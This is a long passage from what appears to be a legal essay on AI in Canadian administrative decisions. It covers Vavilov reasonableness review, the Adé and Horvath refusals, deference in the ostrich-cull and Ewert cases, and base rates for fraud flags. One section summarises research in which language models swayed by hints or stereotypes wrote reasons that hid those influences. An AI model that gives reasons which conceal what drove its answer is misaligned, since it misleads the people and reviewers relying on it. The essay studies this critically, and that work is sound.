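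The case law gives Diab considerable support. A reviewing judge starts from the written reasons, reads them with the record, and does not normally ask what the official was thinking. *Haghshenas* also supports Diab, since the judge said that reasonableness decides the case whether or not anyone used AI. Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, a law firm's commentary, likewise concludes from the ruling that using AI in administrative decisions is not unreasonable in itself.

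But some passages of *Vavilov* are about how the official reached the result. The Supreme Court told judges not to ignore the decision-maker's actual rationale. It also said that an official who picks an outcome and then reverse-engineers a reading of the statute has not interpreted it. If only the written reasons mattered, nobody could object to skilful reverse-engineering. Diab could reply that judges detect the practice from strained logic in the reasons, and that officials who hid it well have always got away with it. That is probably true, but the difficulty of proving the practice doesn't make it lawful.

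His argument also leaves open who had the authority to decide. Even if a model wrote excellent reasons, a court might quash the decision for delegation because the statute gave it to a person, as the judge did with the arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ*. So the argument matters most where a statute lets a system decide, or where an official has considered a model's draft and adopted it.

### Language models that decided cases

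Adam Unikowsky, an American appellate lawyer, ran the best-known trials of the kind Diab has in mind. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, recounts that he gave entire case files to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it for judicial opinions. In June 2024 he reported on 37 cases that the US Supreme Court had decided that term. Working from the briefs, Claude 3 Opus reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them. In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's.

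Someone who always guessed "reverse" would have scored about as well as the model's 27 out of 37, because the Supreme Court overturns the lower court in roughly seven cases out of ten. The quality of the opinions is better evidence for Diab than the score, but only Unikowsky graded them. The model also had briefs from some of the best advocates in the country, who had already found the relevant law and arranged the arguments. A visa officer doesn't have briefs like these and works from documents such as bank statements and a letter from an employer.

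A year later Unikowsky tested Claude as an advocate. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how he gave Claude Opus 4 the written arguments and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued himself, and then asked it the justices' real questions. Many of the answers sounded plausible, though the model sometimes missed the point of a question.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the ruling under appeal followed precedent. The judges had responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, even when the researchers reworded the prompt to make it behave more like the judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they tested GPT-5 on a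 dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. It gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52 per cent for the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem.

So a model can do better than a judge on a narrow legal question with a right answer. GPT-4o was right to ignore how sympathetic the war crimes defendant was, because that was legally irrelevant. But in Mavis Baker's application, the officer had to weigh the hardship to her and her children. The experiment didn't test whether a model would give hardship its proper weight when the law requires it.

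In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) turned to questions that call for more judgment, rerunning three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. He replaced the participants with language models, which made nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Legal textbooks on negligence put the costs and benefits of a precaution first, but the models, like the human participants, gave more weight to social conformity. They had picked up how people actually judge, including where it departs from the official account. That is useful for Arbel, who wants to estimate what ordinary people think. But a model used in a government office might judge by custom and then write reasons in the language of the textbook.

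### Does the written reasoning match what produced the answer?

A language model produces text in small pieces, calculating each one from everything before it, so it matters whether the decision or the reasons come first. If an official asks for the decision first, a model that has written "refused" will then produce reasons that fit a refusal. If the reasons come first, the decision is calculated partly from them. But a fact in the file, such as the applicant's country, can still influence both the reasons and the decision without appearing in either.

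Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. They can test this by adding or changing one factor, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions that factor.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers as if they had reached them on the merits. The researchers read 426 such explanations and found one that mentioned the bias.

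Another of their tests is closer to a visa file. The models were given descriptions of two people, of different races for example, with one weak piece of evidence about each, and had to choose which had probably done something wrong. The researchers then swapped the evidence and asked again. A model that based its answer on the evidence should have changed it, but the models sometimes chose the same person both times, in line with a stereotype. Their explanations treated a detail as suspicious in one version and unimportant in the other. Either explanation would have looked sensible to someone who read only that one.

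That year a team at Anthropic tried a different method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It usually changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, where the model would have given the same answer whatever the reasoning contained.

Newer "reasoning models" write a long working-out before they answer, but it can omit something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. They then checked the cases where the hint had changed the answer to see whether the working-out disclosed its use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's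 in 39 per cent. The working-out tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a judge shouldn't take thoroughness as a sign that it discloses what influenced the answer.

Hints in a quiz are artificial, and other researchers have found better results in different conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied later in 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough that a model needed to work through it in writing, the writing nearly always showed it doing so. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for pairs of questions where a model argued plausibly for two answers that could not both be right. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7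 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

All these models are now old, and a department shouldn't apply their percentages to the models it buys today. The METR finding suggests a pattern that may last longer. A model has to write out a difficult calculation, so an investigator can see it, but a nationality or a surname can influence the model without it writing anything. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that when prompts about job applications included realistic details about the employer, the rates at which models recommended interviews differed by up to 12 per cent with the candidate's race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could infer these traits from clues such as the candidate's college, and the bias didn't show in their written reasoning.

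### People misreport their reasons too

Diab's side can make the strong reply that human reasons are often unfaithful too. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, nobody mentioned position. GPT-3.5 made much the same mistake when it drifted towards option A and then didn't mention this in its reasons.

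The war crimes experiment is even more relevant because its subjects were judges. In the original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn also collected the judges' written reasons. The defendant's personal characteristics had a large effect on the outcome, and the precedent had no detectable effect. But the judges wrote about the precedent and policy, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

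This was a small study of one case, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a decision is unreasonable merely because its written reasons left out a cause, since many judgments would then be unreasonable. Sarid and Ben-Zvi treat misreported motives as occasional slips, but the judges' reasons suggest that they may be fairly common when a case is close and a judge feels sympathy.

The comparison with human officers doesn't excuse everything, however. Officers have different prejudices, so an applicant who gets a biased one may do better with the next, but a department that uses one model applies the same bias to every file. A model is also much easier to test. A department can't make an officer forget a file and decide it again with the applicant's country changed, but it can do this with a model a thousand times in an afternoon. If it could have checked for a hidden influence and chose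 not to, pointing out that officers are influenced in hidden ways too is a poor defence.

### Pasquale's objection

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, has an objection that would remain even if the explanations were faithful. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), he argues that in many cases a human being must work out the answer to the applicant's arguments, because thinking about them is part of what the state owes her. He makes an exception for simple decisions with low stakes, such as a camera ticketing a driver who ran a red light or a website issuing a fishing licence, provided people can appeal to a person reasonably soon.

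His main example is Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment benefit appeals. A Google AI service would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it. The state expected each ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours. If the referee disagreed, she would have to rewrite the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

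Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, and under this plan disagreeing takes a referee more work than signing. Pasquale also reports that experts are concerned that courts defer to referees on facts, so a mistake in a decision that a referee carelessly signed might survive an appeal. The same could happen in Canada, where a reviewing judge won't normally reweigh the evidence.

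Supporters of such plans compare the model to a law clerk who drafts a memo for a judge. Pasquale thinks the comparison fails, because a clerk has some experience of the world and can understand what a refusal would do to someone, while a model only predicts the next piece of text. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a result. Paar adds that improving the abilities AI already has will not supply the missing ones. A philosophical article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, goes further, arguing that an AI judge's decisions would be deficient as legal decisions even if nobody could tell them from a human's.

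Paar's claim about legal skills is hard to maintain after *Silicon Formalism*, at least for questions like the one GPT-5 answered. "It only predicts text" describes how a model works and doesn't settle how good its arguments are. The point about experience is stronger when the official must judge hardship or decide whether a witness is telling the truth. But if the deficiency doesn't show in the reasons, a judge reviewing them has no basis for faulting them on that ground. The argument about experience is one to put to a legislature considering whether to authorise automated decisions.

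Pasquale's other reply to the clerk comparison is that Australian courts have required some decision-makers to consider people's submissions themselves. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a statute required a minister to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred. He relied on a summary, and the judges found that he had not met the requirement. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations. Pasquale accepts that nobody can expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page submission, but thinks the core arguments need the minister's own attention.

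Canadian law is less demanding about who reads the material. The Court in *Vavilov* did not object that an analyst had written the Registrar's reasons. *Tickner* also depended on a statute that required the minister to consider the material. *Tickner* would still be a useful precedent for a Canadian applicant whose officer had read a generated summary instead of her letters, particularly if the statute required the officer to consider what she had submitted.

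Daly is more hopeful. On Administrative Law Matters, he has suggested that officials could use generative AI to write reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than those they could write alone, though he warns that a lazy official may let it decide. If an official reads the file and makes up her mind before using a model to explain her decision clearly, most of Pasquale's objection no longer applies. The judge's point in *ARIHQ* still does, that people often find the flaw in their first impression while trying to write down their reasons.

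### Adé: a scientist who supposedly wired control panels

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence. IRCC refused her application in February 2026, saying that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), citing the Toronto Star, reports that the letter listed her duties as including wiring control circuits, building panels for robots and troubleshooting. She had never done any of this work or claimed to have done it.

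The letter mentioned the use of generative AI and said a human officer had verified all generated content. The Star believed this was the first refusal in which IRCC had disclosed using generative AI. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how a person could have checked the content. He told the newspaper that he would "love to see what the officer saw", according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets her nationality wrong. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it. Vukelic asked for reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

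A judge would only have had to compare the letter with the application to see that the officer had misunderstood the evidence. She wouldn't have needed to find out whether a model or a tired employee had invented the duties, mixed up two files or copied the duties from a description of another occupation. Cassandra Fultz, who handles immigration cases, likewise says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the source of a stock refusal's wording hardly matters if the wording fails *Vavilov* either way.

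IRCC's reply is harder to accept. The department also told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. But the refusal rested on a comparison between Adé's duties and the experience she claimed. If a model supplied the duties, it supplied half of that comparison, and the officer who signed the letter judged her on duties that weren't hers. IRCC's claim that generative AI "played no part in the decision" can be true only if the false duties came from somewhere else, and the department did not say where in its published answer.

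The notice about human verification would not have helped IRCC in court, since the error shows that the verification failed. It may even have hurt IRCC's case, because without the notice, a government lawyer could have called the paragraph a clerical slip.

### Horvath: a quotation from nowhere

Dezso Horvath came to Canada from Hungary and received refugee status in 2016. Six years later, the border agency learned that Hungary had issued a warrant for him for harassment, apparently of a former partner. Horvath said that he had not known about the charge and that the police force he used to work for had invented it in retaliation. The government asked the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that grants refugee status, to revoke his status, and the tribunal did so in December 2024. The tribunal member found that Horvath had concealed the offence and that he could not have received refugee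 status if he had declared it, because the Refugee Convention excludes anyone who has committed a "serious non-political crime" abroad.

The decision then depended on whether harassment was serious enough. Without naming a case, the member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. When Horvath challenged the decision, Justice Angus Grant searched the Federal Court's rulings but could not find the quotation. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had noticed the problem too, but had attributed it to a typographical error.

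Grant did not accept that. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, and would not have worried much about an accurate paraphrase of settled law without a citation. But the member had quoted an apparently non-existent ruling, and the quotation seemed to settle the very question he had to decide. Grant also faulted him for ignoring Horvath's actual sentence of 180 hours of community work, which suggests that the Hungarian court did not regard the offence as very grave. Taking the errors together, Grant set the decision aside on 3 November 2026 and sent the case to a different member.

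Nobody raised AI in the case. Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that he doubted a tool was involved. The government had given the tribunal a large volume of case law, and Ivanyi thinks the member misunderstood it and was careless. The Immigration and Refugee Board, to which the tribunal belongs, answered that it directs members not to use AI in their decisions, including to write them. That was the rule in November 2026, which doesn't prove that the member followed it two years earlier. But one false quotation is much weaker evidence of AI than the five invented authorities in *ARIHQ*.

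A wrong citation number in a court decision doesn't show that AI wrote it, because people made citation errors long before they had chatbots. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reported that the legal research company Courtready checked nearly 2,500 decisions that the Federal Court published between January 2025 and August 2026 and found 38 in which a case name had the wrong citation number. Under its own guidelines, the Court won't use AI to help make judgments without first consulting the public, and Courtready's co-founder said he raised the errors partly so that nobody would mistake them for AI's work. A wrong number attached to a real case is also a less serious error than an invented quotation.

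Horvath won without having to prove where the quotation came from, which fits Diab's view that the stated reasons are what count. But Grant also wrote that it was "completely unclear" how the quotation had come into existence and, more importantly, what role it had played in the member's thinking. A judge who considered only the written reasons could have struck out the false sentence and asked whether the rest was cogent enough. Grant instead treated uncertainty about the real basis of the decision as a reason to distrust it, which gives Diab's opponents some support.

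### Accurate reasons that hide the cause

Adé and Horvath could point to visible errors. A department could prevent many such errors by checking every citation against a database and every stated fact against the file, and better models will make fewer of them. Decisions without these errors will be harder to challenge.

Suppose two people apply for six-month visits. They have the same savings, the same kind of job and no previous travel, but come from different countries. A model drafts a refusal for one of them, on the stated grounds that her savings would last only four months, her employer's letter gives no date for her return, and she has no record of leaving a foreign country on time. It drafts an approval for the other, on the stated grounds that his savings cover most of the stay, his employer supports the trip, and a first-time traveller cannot have a travel record. Every statement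 is true, and each draft addresses the evidence. Either result could be reasonable under *Vavilov*. A judge who sees only the refusal will probably uphold it, even though the applicant's country determined the result.

An officer who verifies the draft would not catch this either, because she would compare its sentences with the file and find them correct. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, citing internal IRCC figures in New Canadian Media, says officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. That leaves little time to consider what the draft would have said about another applicant.

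Diab can consistently reply that the refusal should stand, since it would also stand if a human officer with the same prejudice had written the same reasons. But reasons used to be better evidence of a sound decision than they are now. A person who has reached a bad result often struggles to justify it, and sometimes changes her mind while trying, so a cogent explanation suggested that the result had survived some scrutiny. A model can write a cogent paragraph for either side of a close case in seconds. If it can do so equally well for the right result and the wrong one, a judge can learn very little from the paragraph about whether the result is right.

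Daly suggests that a court could require an official to disclose the prompts, but he would have the court look for signs of AI on the face of the decision, such as an invented case. These drafts contain no such signs, so his suggestion is of limited use here. He also proposes that tribunals use internal systems that mark generated text. The applicant would then at least know that a model had written the paragraph about her savings, but not why it had written that paragraph instead of the other one.

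In *Baker*, the junior officer wrote his stereotypes into his notes, and the Supreme Court found bias from those notes. A language model influenced by the same stereotypes would more likely have written measured reasons about Mavis Baker's finances. To find out whether her nationality had counted against her, her lawyer would then have had to run the file again with the same model and prompt but a different nationality.

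## How much should a court defer to a model's technical findings?

If an applicant showed that the model treated her file differently when her nationality was changed, the department might answer that it had tested the model on thousands of files and found it accurate. Canadian judges are reluctant to second-guess technical findings like this one. Whether they should be as reluctant here depends on why they defer to such findings and on exactly what the department found.

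### Why courts defer

*Dunsmuir* gave several grounds for deference. According to ABlawg's *Cases Considered*, judges were to respect both the legislature's choice to leave some matters to administrators and decisions that draw on "particular expertise and experiences". Over the next decade, the courts relied heavily on expertise. In *Presumptive Deference and the Role of Expertise on Questions of Law*, Bowman (2019), a practising environmental lawyer, complains that judges presumed expertise instead of checking for it. An applicant could hardly rebut the presumption, and Bowman feared that it would become the explanation for why a decision was reasonable.

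Later that year, *Vavilov* based deference on the legislature's choice of decision-maker instead, as Daly explains in *Unresolved Issues after Vavilov*. An agency now has to show its expertise in its reasons. Daly notes in *Canadian Labour Law after Vavilov* that this applies even to labour tribunals, whose expertise was the original basis for deference in Canada. The two minority judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Vavilov* judgment objected that the majority "removes expertise from the equation entirely". In their view, officials who apply a statute every day learn its purposes, its specialised terms and the practical effects of different interpretations.

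Neither ground for deference extends easily to a model. Parliament gave immigration decisions to the Minister and her officers, and the clause on automated systems lets them use software but doesn't specify which. A vendor has an even weaker claim to deference, since no legislature chose the company or its product. If deference depends on the legislature's choice of decision-maker, a court owes it to the agency that bought the model, and only for what the agency itself decided.

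The argument from expertise is a little better. A model may be trained on a million files, more than any officer has seen. But someone at the agency still has to show that the model's predictions are good, and a vendor's sales brochure doesn't show that. Judges don't expect food inspectors to build their own laboratory equipment, but the inspectors should know whether it works on the samples they test.

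### Choosing a system, validating it and applying it

A department that refuses someone because of a model's output has decided to use the system, accepted that it measures what it should, and concluded that its result is correct for this person. A court has reason to treat these three determinations differently, even if the department defends them all by saying that the model is validated, because the law and the evidence leave the department more room on some than on others.

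The choice to use an AI system is mostly a policy decision. A department has to decide how much fraud it will tolerate, how long applicants should wait and how many officers it can pay. If the statute permits the tool, a judge has little basis for interfering, even if she thinks the money would have been better spent on staff.

The claim that the system works is a factual one that can be tested, and this testing is called validation. A judge shouldn't redo the statistics, but she can ask whether the agency has validated the model, whether it tested the version now in use, and whether the people in the test resemble the applicant. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* explains that findings about a group apply to one offender only if that offender does not differ from the group in ways that affect risk.

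An officer often needs no technical skill to reach a conclusion about one person, because the officer only reads the system's result from a screen. Deciding whether that result satisfies the statute in the applicant's case takes ordinary reasoning, which judges review every day. A court should therefore give "the system flagged her" the least weight on this question.

### The ostrich case

The main recent ruling on scientific findings concerns a farm in British Columbia that kept about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens, near a pond that attracted wild ducks. In December 2024, between 25 and 30 of the birds died within three weeks. The farm did not report the deaths, but the Canadian Food Inspection Agency received an anonymous tip, and inspectors sampled two carcasses. On 31 December a laboratory found avian influenza in the samples, and 41 minutes later an inspector ordered the farm to dispose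 of the entire flock.

The inspector was following the agency's "stamping-out" policy, which requires destroying every susceptible bird with the same likelihood of exposure after one positive test. A committee can exempt birds that form a separate group and meet certain criteria, but it rejected the farm's request on 10 January.

In *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025), the farm argued before the Federal Court of Appeal that the lower court judge had deferred too much to the agency's scientists. Canadian judges have often remarked that a court is not an "academy of science", and the farm contended that this line of cases was no longer good law after *Vavilov*. The three appeal judges disagreed, holding that *Vavilov*'s ordinary limits on reweighing evidence also apply to scientific findings.

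The agency had given no reasons for the policy or the order, so the judges turned to the record. It included South African research on ostriches and avian influenza, and an international standard that supported stamping out. It also included trade evidence that a country can regain disease-free status after 28 days if it culls, but must otherwise go at least 12 months without a detection in poultry. The agency had considered and rejected both selective culling and letting the virus run its course. The Court upheld the policy, the order and the refusal of an exemption.

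The Supreme Court of Canada (2025) refused to hear a further appeal, and the cull went ahead. Blake (2025), in *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull*, thinks the farm was bound to lose because nobody can challenge the wisdom of a policy on judicial review. Wilson and Rivers (2026), in *Ostrich cull not legally inevitable*, reply that the loss only looked inevitable because of Canada's outdated approach to governing outbreaks.

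The *Health of Animals Act* allows the Minister to destroy an animal that is merely "suspected" of infection or has been close to an infected one. Two infected carcasses were therefore enough, in law, to condemn the rest of the flock, though nobody had tested most of the birds. A department with a risk model could see support in this ruling, because a test result led to a drastic order in under an hour and the inspector had no discretion. But an officer deciding under a statute whether an applicant submitted a false document has no similar power to act on what other applicants did.

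The agency also had an extensive file on its policy. Justice Zinn, whose judgment the farm was appealing, had written that a court reviewing a policy should verify that the agency has "sufficiently demonstrated" its technical expertise. He found that the agency had updated its policy repeatedly and consulted outside experts. A court would have much less to defer to if a department's file on a model held only a contract and a user manual.

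The ruling's limit on new evidence could be especially hard on people whom a faulty model has misjudged. The farm tried to submit evidence that its surviving birds had recovered, but the Court refused to admit it because judges, with few exceptions, review a decision on the evidence the agency had at the time. Suppose researchers find, a year after a visa refusal, that the model performs badly on people from the applicant's country. A court would normally not consider that study, and the applicant would have to ask the department to reconsider.

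### Ewert: risk scores that nobody had checked

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He spent almost two decades trying to establish whether five risk tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used on him worked on Indigenous people. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist assesses psychopathy but is also used to predict reoffending, and the other four assess the risk of violent or sexual crimes. The developers had tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous. None of the tools is AI, but a predictive model raises the same problem. The Service considered some of the scores when deciding Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted absences, and whether to recommend parole.

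Ewert first complained in April 2000. The Service conceded that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance, saying it was reviewing its tools. He applied for judicial review and lost in 2007, and again on appeal in 2008, largely because the Service's review was still under way. Nothing suggests that the Service ever finished it. Ewert had therefore already tried ordinary judicial review, and the judges had accepted the Service's promise of research without requiring it to produce any.

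Ewert also sued, and the case went to trial in 2015. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently on Indigenous people, but he could not tell whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The government's expert considered the tools valid, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help and ruled for Ewert. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling because Ewert had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results.

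In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges found that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken section 24(1) of the *Corrections and Conditional Release Act*. The section requires the Service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Justice Wagner rejected the government's arguments that this meant keeping accurate records and that a risk score can only be more or less predictive, not accurate or inaccurate. In his view, a finding that someone is likely to reoffend violently is information about that person, and the Service must rely on scores that predict risk strongly rather than poorly. The government also defended the risk-assessment tools as an objective safeguard against bias in clinicians' judgments, which Wagner thought was "all the more reason" to make sure they were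 accurate.

Ewert only had to show that the Service had good reason to doubt the tools and could have done the research but hadn't. He did not have to prove that the tools were wrong. The Service had known of the concerns since 2000, and had tested some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. Wagner also relied on a section of the Act that requires correctional practices to respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of Indigenous people. He held that if the Service wanted to keep the five tools, it had to study whether they worked differently on Indigenous offenders, and then perhaps modify their use or abandon them.

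Ewert's constitutional claims failed because Hart's uncertainty was not enough to support them. He needed evidence that the tools had no rational connection to predicting risk, or that they actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The Court granted a declaration that the Service had breached its statutory duty, but this did not invalidate any decision about him. To challenge a decision, he would have had to start again with an application for judicial review.

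*Ewert* is often useful in arguments about algorithms, but the Court decided whether the Service had obeyed a particular statutory duty of accuracy, not whether any decision about Ewert was reasonable. Someone whose statute contains no such duty can't simply rely on the result. Ewert won by showing that the Service had no evidence on accuracy, but on ordinary review an applicant has to show that the decision was unreasonable, and *Universal Ostrich Farms* makes that hard to do by attacking the facts.

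An applicant may get more help from the dissent. Justices Rowe and Côté read section 24(1) as a rule about record-keeping. But they accepted that a court on judicial review can consider a tool's validity when it decides whether the resulting decision was reasonable, and they thought the Service's further decade of unexplained delay might have been unreasonable. An applicant could build on this by raising a specific, credible doubt about the model with the department before it decides. If the department then relies on the model without answering her, the judge needs no knowledge of statistics to see that it has ignored a central argument.

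Rowe also asked how valid a tool has to be before it counts as accurate, and whether the Service would have to test it separately on Métis people, on women, and on people living on and off reserves. The majority left these practical questions open. A visa office faces the same questions. If it tests its model on every nationality, age group and occupation, it will soon have too few people in each category to produce meaningful figures.

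### What the research found afterwards

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study that responded to *Ewert*. The researchers followed 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men with convictions for sexual crimes, all of whom the authorities had classed as high in risk or need. They tested discrimination (whether men who reoffended had scored higher than men who didn't) and calibration (whether predicted rates of reoffending matched actual rates).

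The Static-99R is a revised version of one of the tools in Ewert's case. A randomly chosen reoffender scored higher on it than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 66 per cent of the time among Indigenous men and 72 per cent among White men, where chance would give 50 per cent. Its predicted reoffending rates also fitted the Indigenous group well. On the similar Static-2002R, the figure for Indigenous men was 61 per cent, too low for the researchers to conclude that it could tell reoffenders from non-reoffenders, and the tool overestimated how many would reoffend. The researchers supported using the Static-99R on Indigenous men but not the Static-2002R, though they cautioned that the ten-year analysis of the Static-2002R included only 101 Indigenous men.

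Nobody could have predicted those two results by reading the scoring sheets, so judges have good reason both to leave the testing to researchers and not to presume that an untested tool works. Even the tool that passed would rank the wrong man higher in about a third of such pairs, so it cannot reliably predict what an individual prisoner will do.

Validation has since become more routine. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) re-examines a scale that the Correctional Service uses alongside professional assessment to set a prisoner's first security level. But the Yellowhead Institute (2024) warns that scales that overestimate reoffending by Indigenous people may also leave out other important risk factors.

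An evaluation by the Government of British Columbia found that its tool for assessing people under supervision predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, but that probation officers scored it inconsistently. Some officers marked a need, such as an addiction, only if they thought it had contributed to the offence, while others marked it whenever it was present. Two officers could therefore give the same person different scores on an item. A department can't answer a complaint about inconsistent scoring by citing how well the tool predicts overall.

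### A flag that is right 27 per cent of the time

Suppose a visa office receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 contain false documents. A model flags the suspicious ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine documents | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **670** | **9,330** | **10,000** |

The department can truthfully report that the model catches 90 per cent of false documents, wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest applicants, and gets about 95 per cent of all files right. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent of files. For a flagged applicant, the more relevant figure is the share of flagged files that contain false documents, which is 180 out of 670, or about 27 per cent. Nearly three in four flagged applicants are honest because honest applicants outnumber the others by 49 to 1,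 so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the false documents do.

The flag is still useful because it raises the probability that a document is false from 2 per cent to 27, which is ample reason to look more closely. Suppose officers ask the banks and employers behind all 670 flagged files to confirm the documents. The banks and employers disown 171 of the 180 false documents and, through clerical mistakes, 9 of the 490 genuine ones, so 95 per cent of the documents they disown are false. An officer who then refuses an applicant can tell her that her bank has no record of the account, and she can respond to that.

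Without such a check, the flag can't support a finding that this applicant submitted a false document, because it is more likely that she didn't. A finding of misrepresentation is also serious, since it usually bars a person from Canada for five years. A judge can accept every number in the table and still reject the officer's reasoning, because the conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers. If Parliament had let officers refuse anyone they "suspected", as it lets the Minister destroy ostriches suspected of having a disease, 27 per cent might have been enough.

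The percentage of flags that are correct also depends on how many applications contain false documents. In an office where 2,000 of 10,000 applications did, the same model would flag 1,800 of those and 400 of the others, and 82 per cent of its flags would be right. This can mislead a department that buys its model. A vendor might test the product on 1,000 false documents and 1,000 genuine ones, find that it flags 900 and 50 respectively, and advertise that 95 per cent of flags are correct. In the first office, the figure would be 27 per cent, even though the vendor reported its test accurately and the software had not changed.

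All of this assumes that somebody knows which documents are false. A real office may never check the 9,330 unflagged files, in which case it won't find the 20 false ones among them. If it also refuses every flagged applicant without checking, its records will show 670 frauds detected and none missed. The office would have to investigate the flagged files and a random sample of the rest to find out how well the model works.

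### A model that does better than officials

The argument for deference is strongest when a department has done that work and the model has proved more accurate than the department's own officers. Officers working without the flag might, for example, catch 100 of the 200 false applications and wrongly suspect 980 honest people. The model catches 80 more false applications and wrongly flags 490 fewer honest people. A judge who demanded more from the model than she demands from officers would push the department back to a method that is worse for nearly everyone, including most applicants. She is also badly placed to overrule a test on 10,000 files on the basis of one expert's critical affidavit. The sensible part of the government's case in *Ewert* was that people's unaided judgments have biases of their own.

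The study of the Static tools doesn't show whether they are more accurate than the unaided judgment of prison staff, because it compared scores with what the men later did and not with anyone's predictions. But where a department has compared a model with unaided staff judgment on its own recent files, a court should generally accept the department's finding that the model works and its choice to use it. *Universal Ostrich Farms* already offers some support for this approach.

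Better overall results can hide much worse results for some people. Suppose 300 of the 490 wrongly flagged applicants come from one country that supplies a tenth of the honest applicants. The model then wrongly flags 31 per cent of honest people from that country and about 2 per cent of everyone else, but the totals in the table stay the same. A department that knew of this risk and published only the totals would be in much the same position as the Correctional Service after 2000, and a court should not defer to its finding as it applies to applicants from that country.

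Comparing a model's accuracy with that of officials also requires a right answer to measure both against. There is one when the question is whether a document is genuine, but no later event shows whether Mavis Baker's hardship was great enough to let her stay. A model could "outperform" officers on applications like hers only by agreeing more often with what other officers had decided. The legislature gave that choice to an official because reasonable people might answer it differently, and a model's accuracy is not a reason to give the choice to the model instead.

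Even where there is a right answer, an official may defer to the model because it is usually right, and the judge may then defer to the official because the legislature chose her to decide. Nobody has then considered whether this applicant is one of the 490. The applicant has the strongest motive to raise that question, but the department holds the test results she would need.

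## Can the applicant and the court see enough to apply the test?

An applicant who wants to prove she is one of the 490 needs evidence, most of which is in the department's computers. A court can order the department to hand over some of it, but only if she can explain why it is relevant.

### How evidence reaches the court

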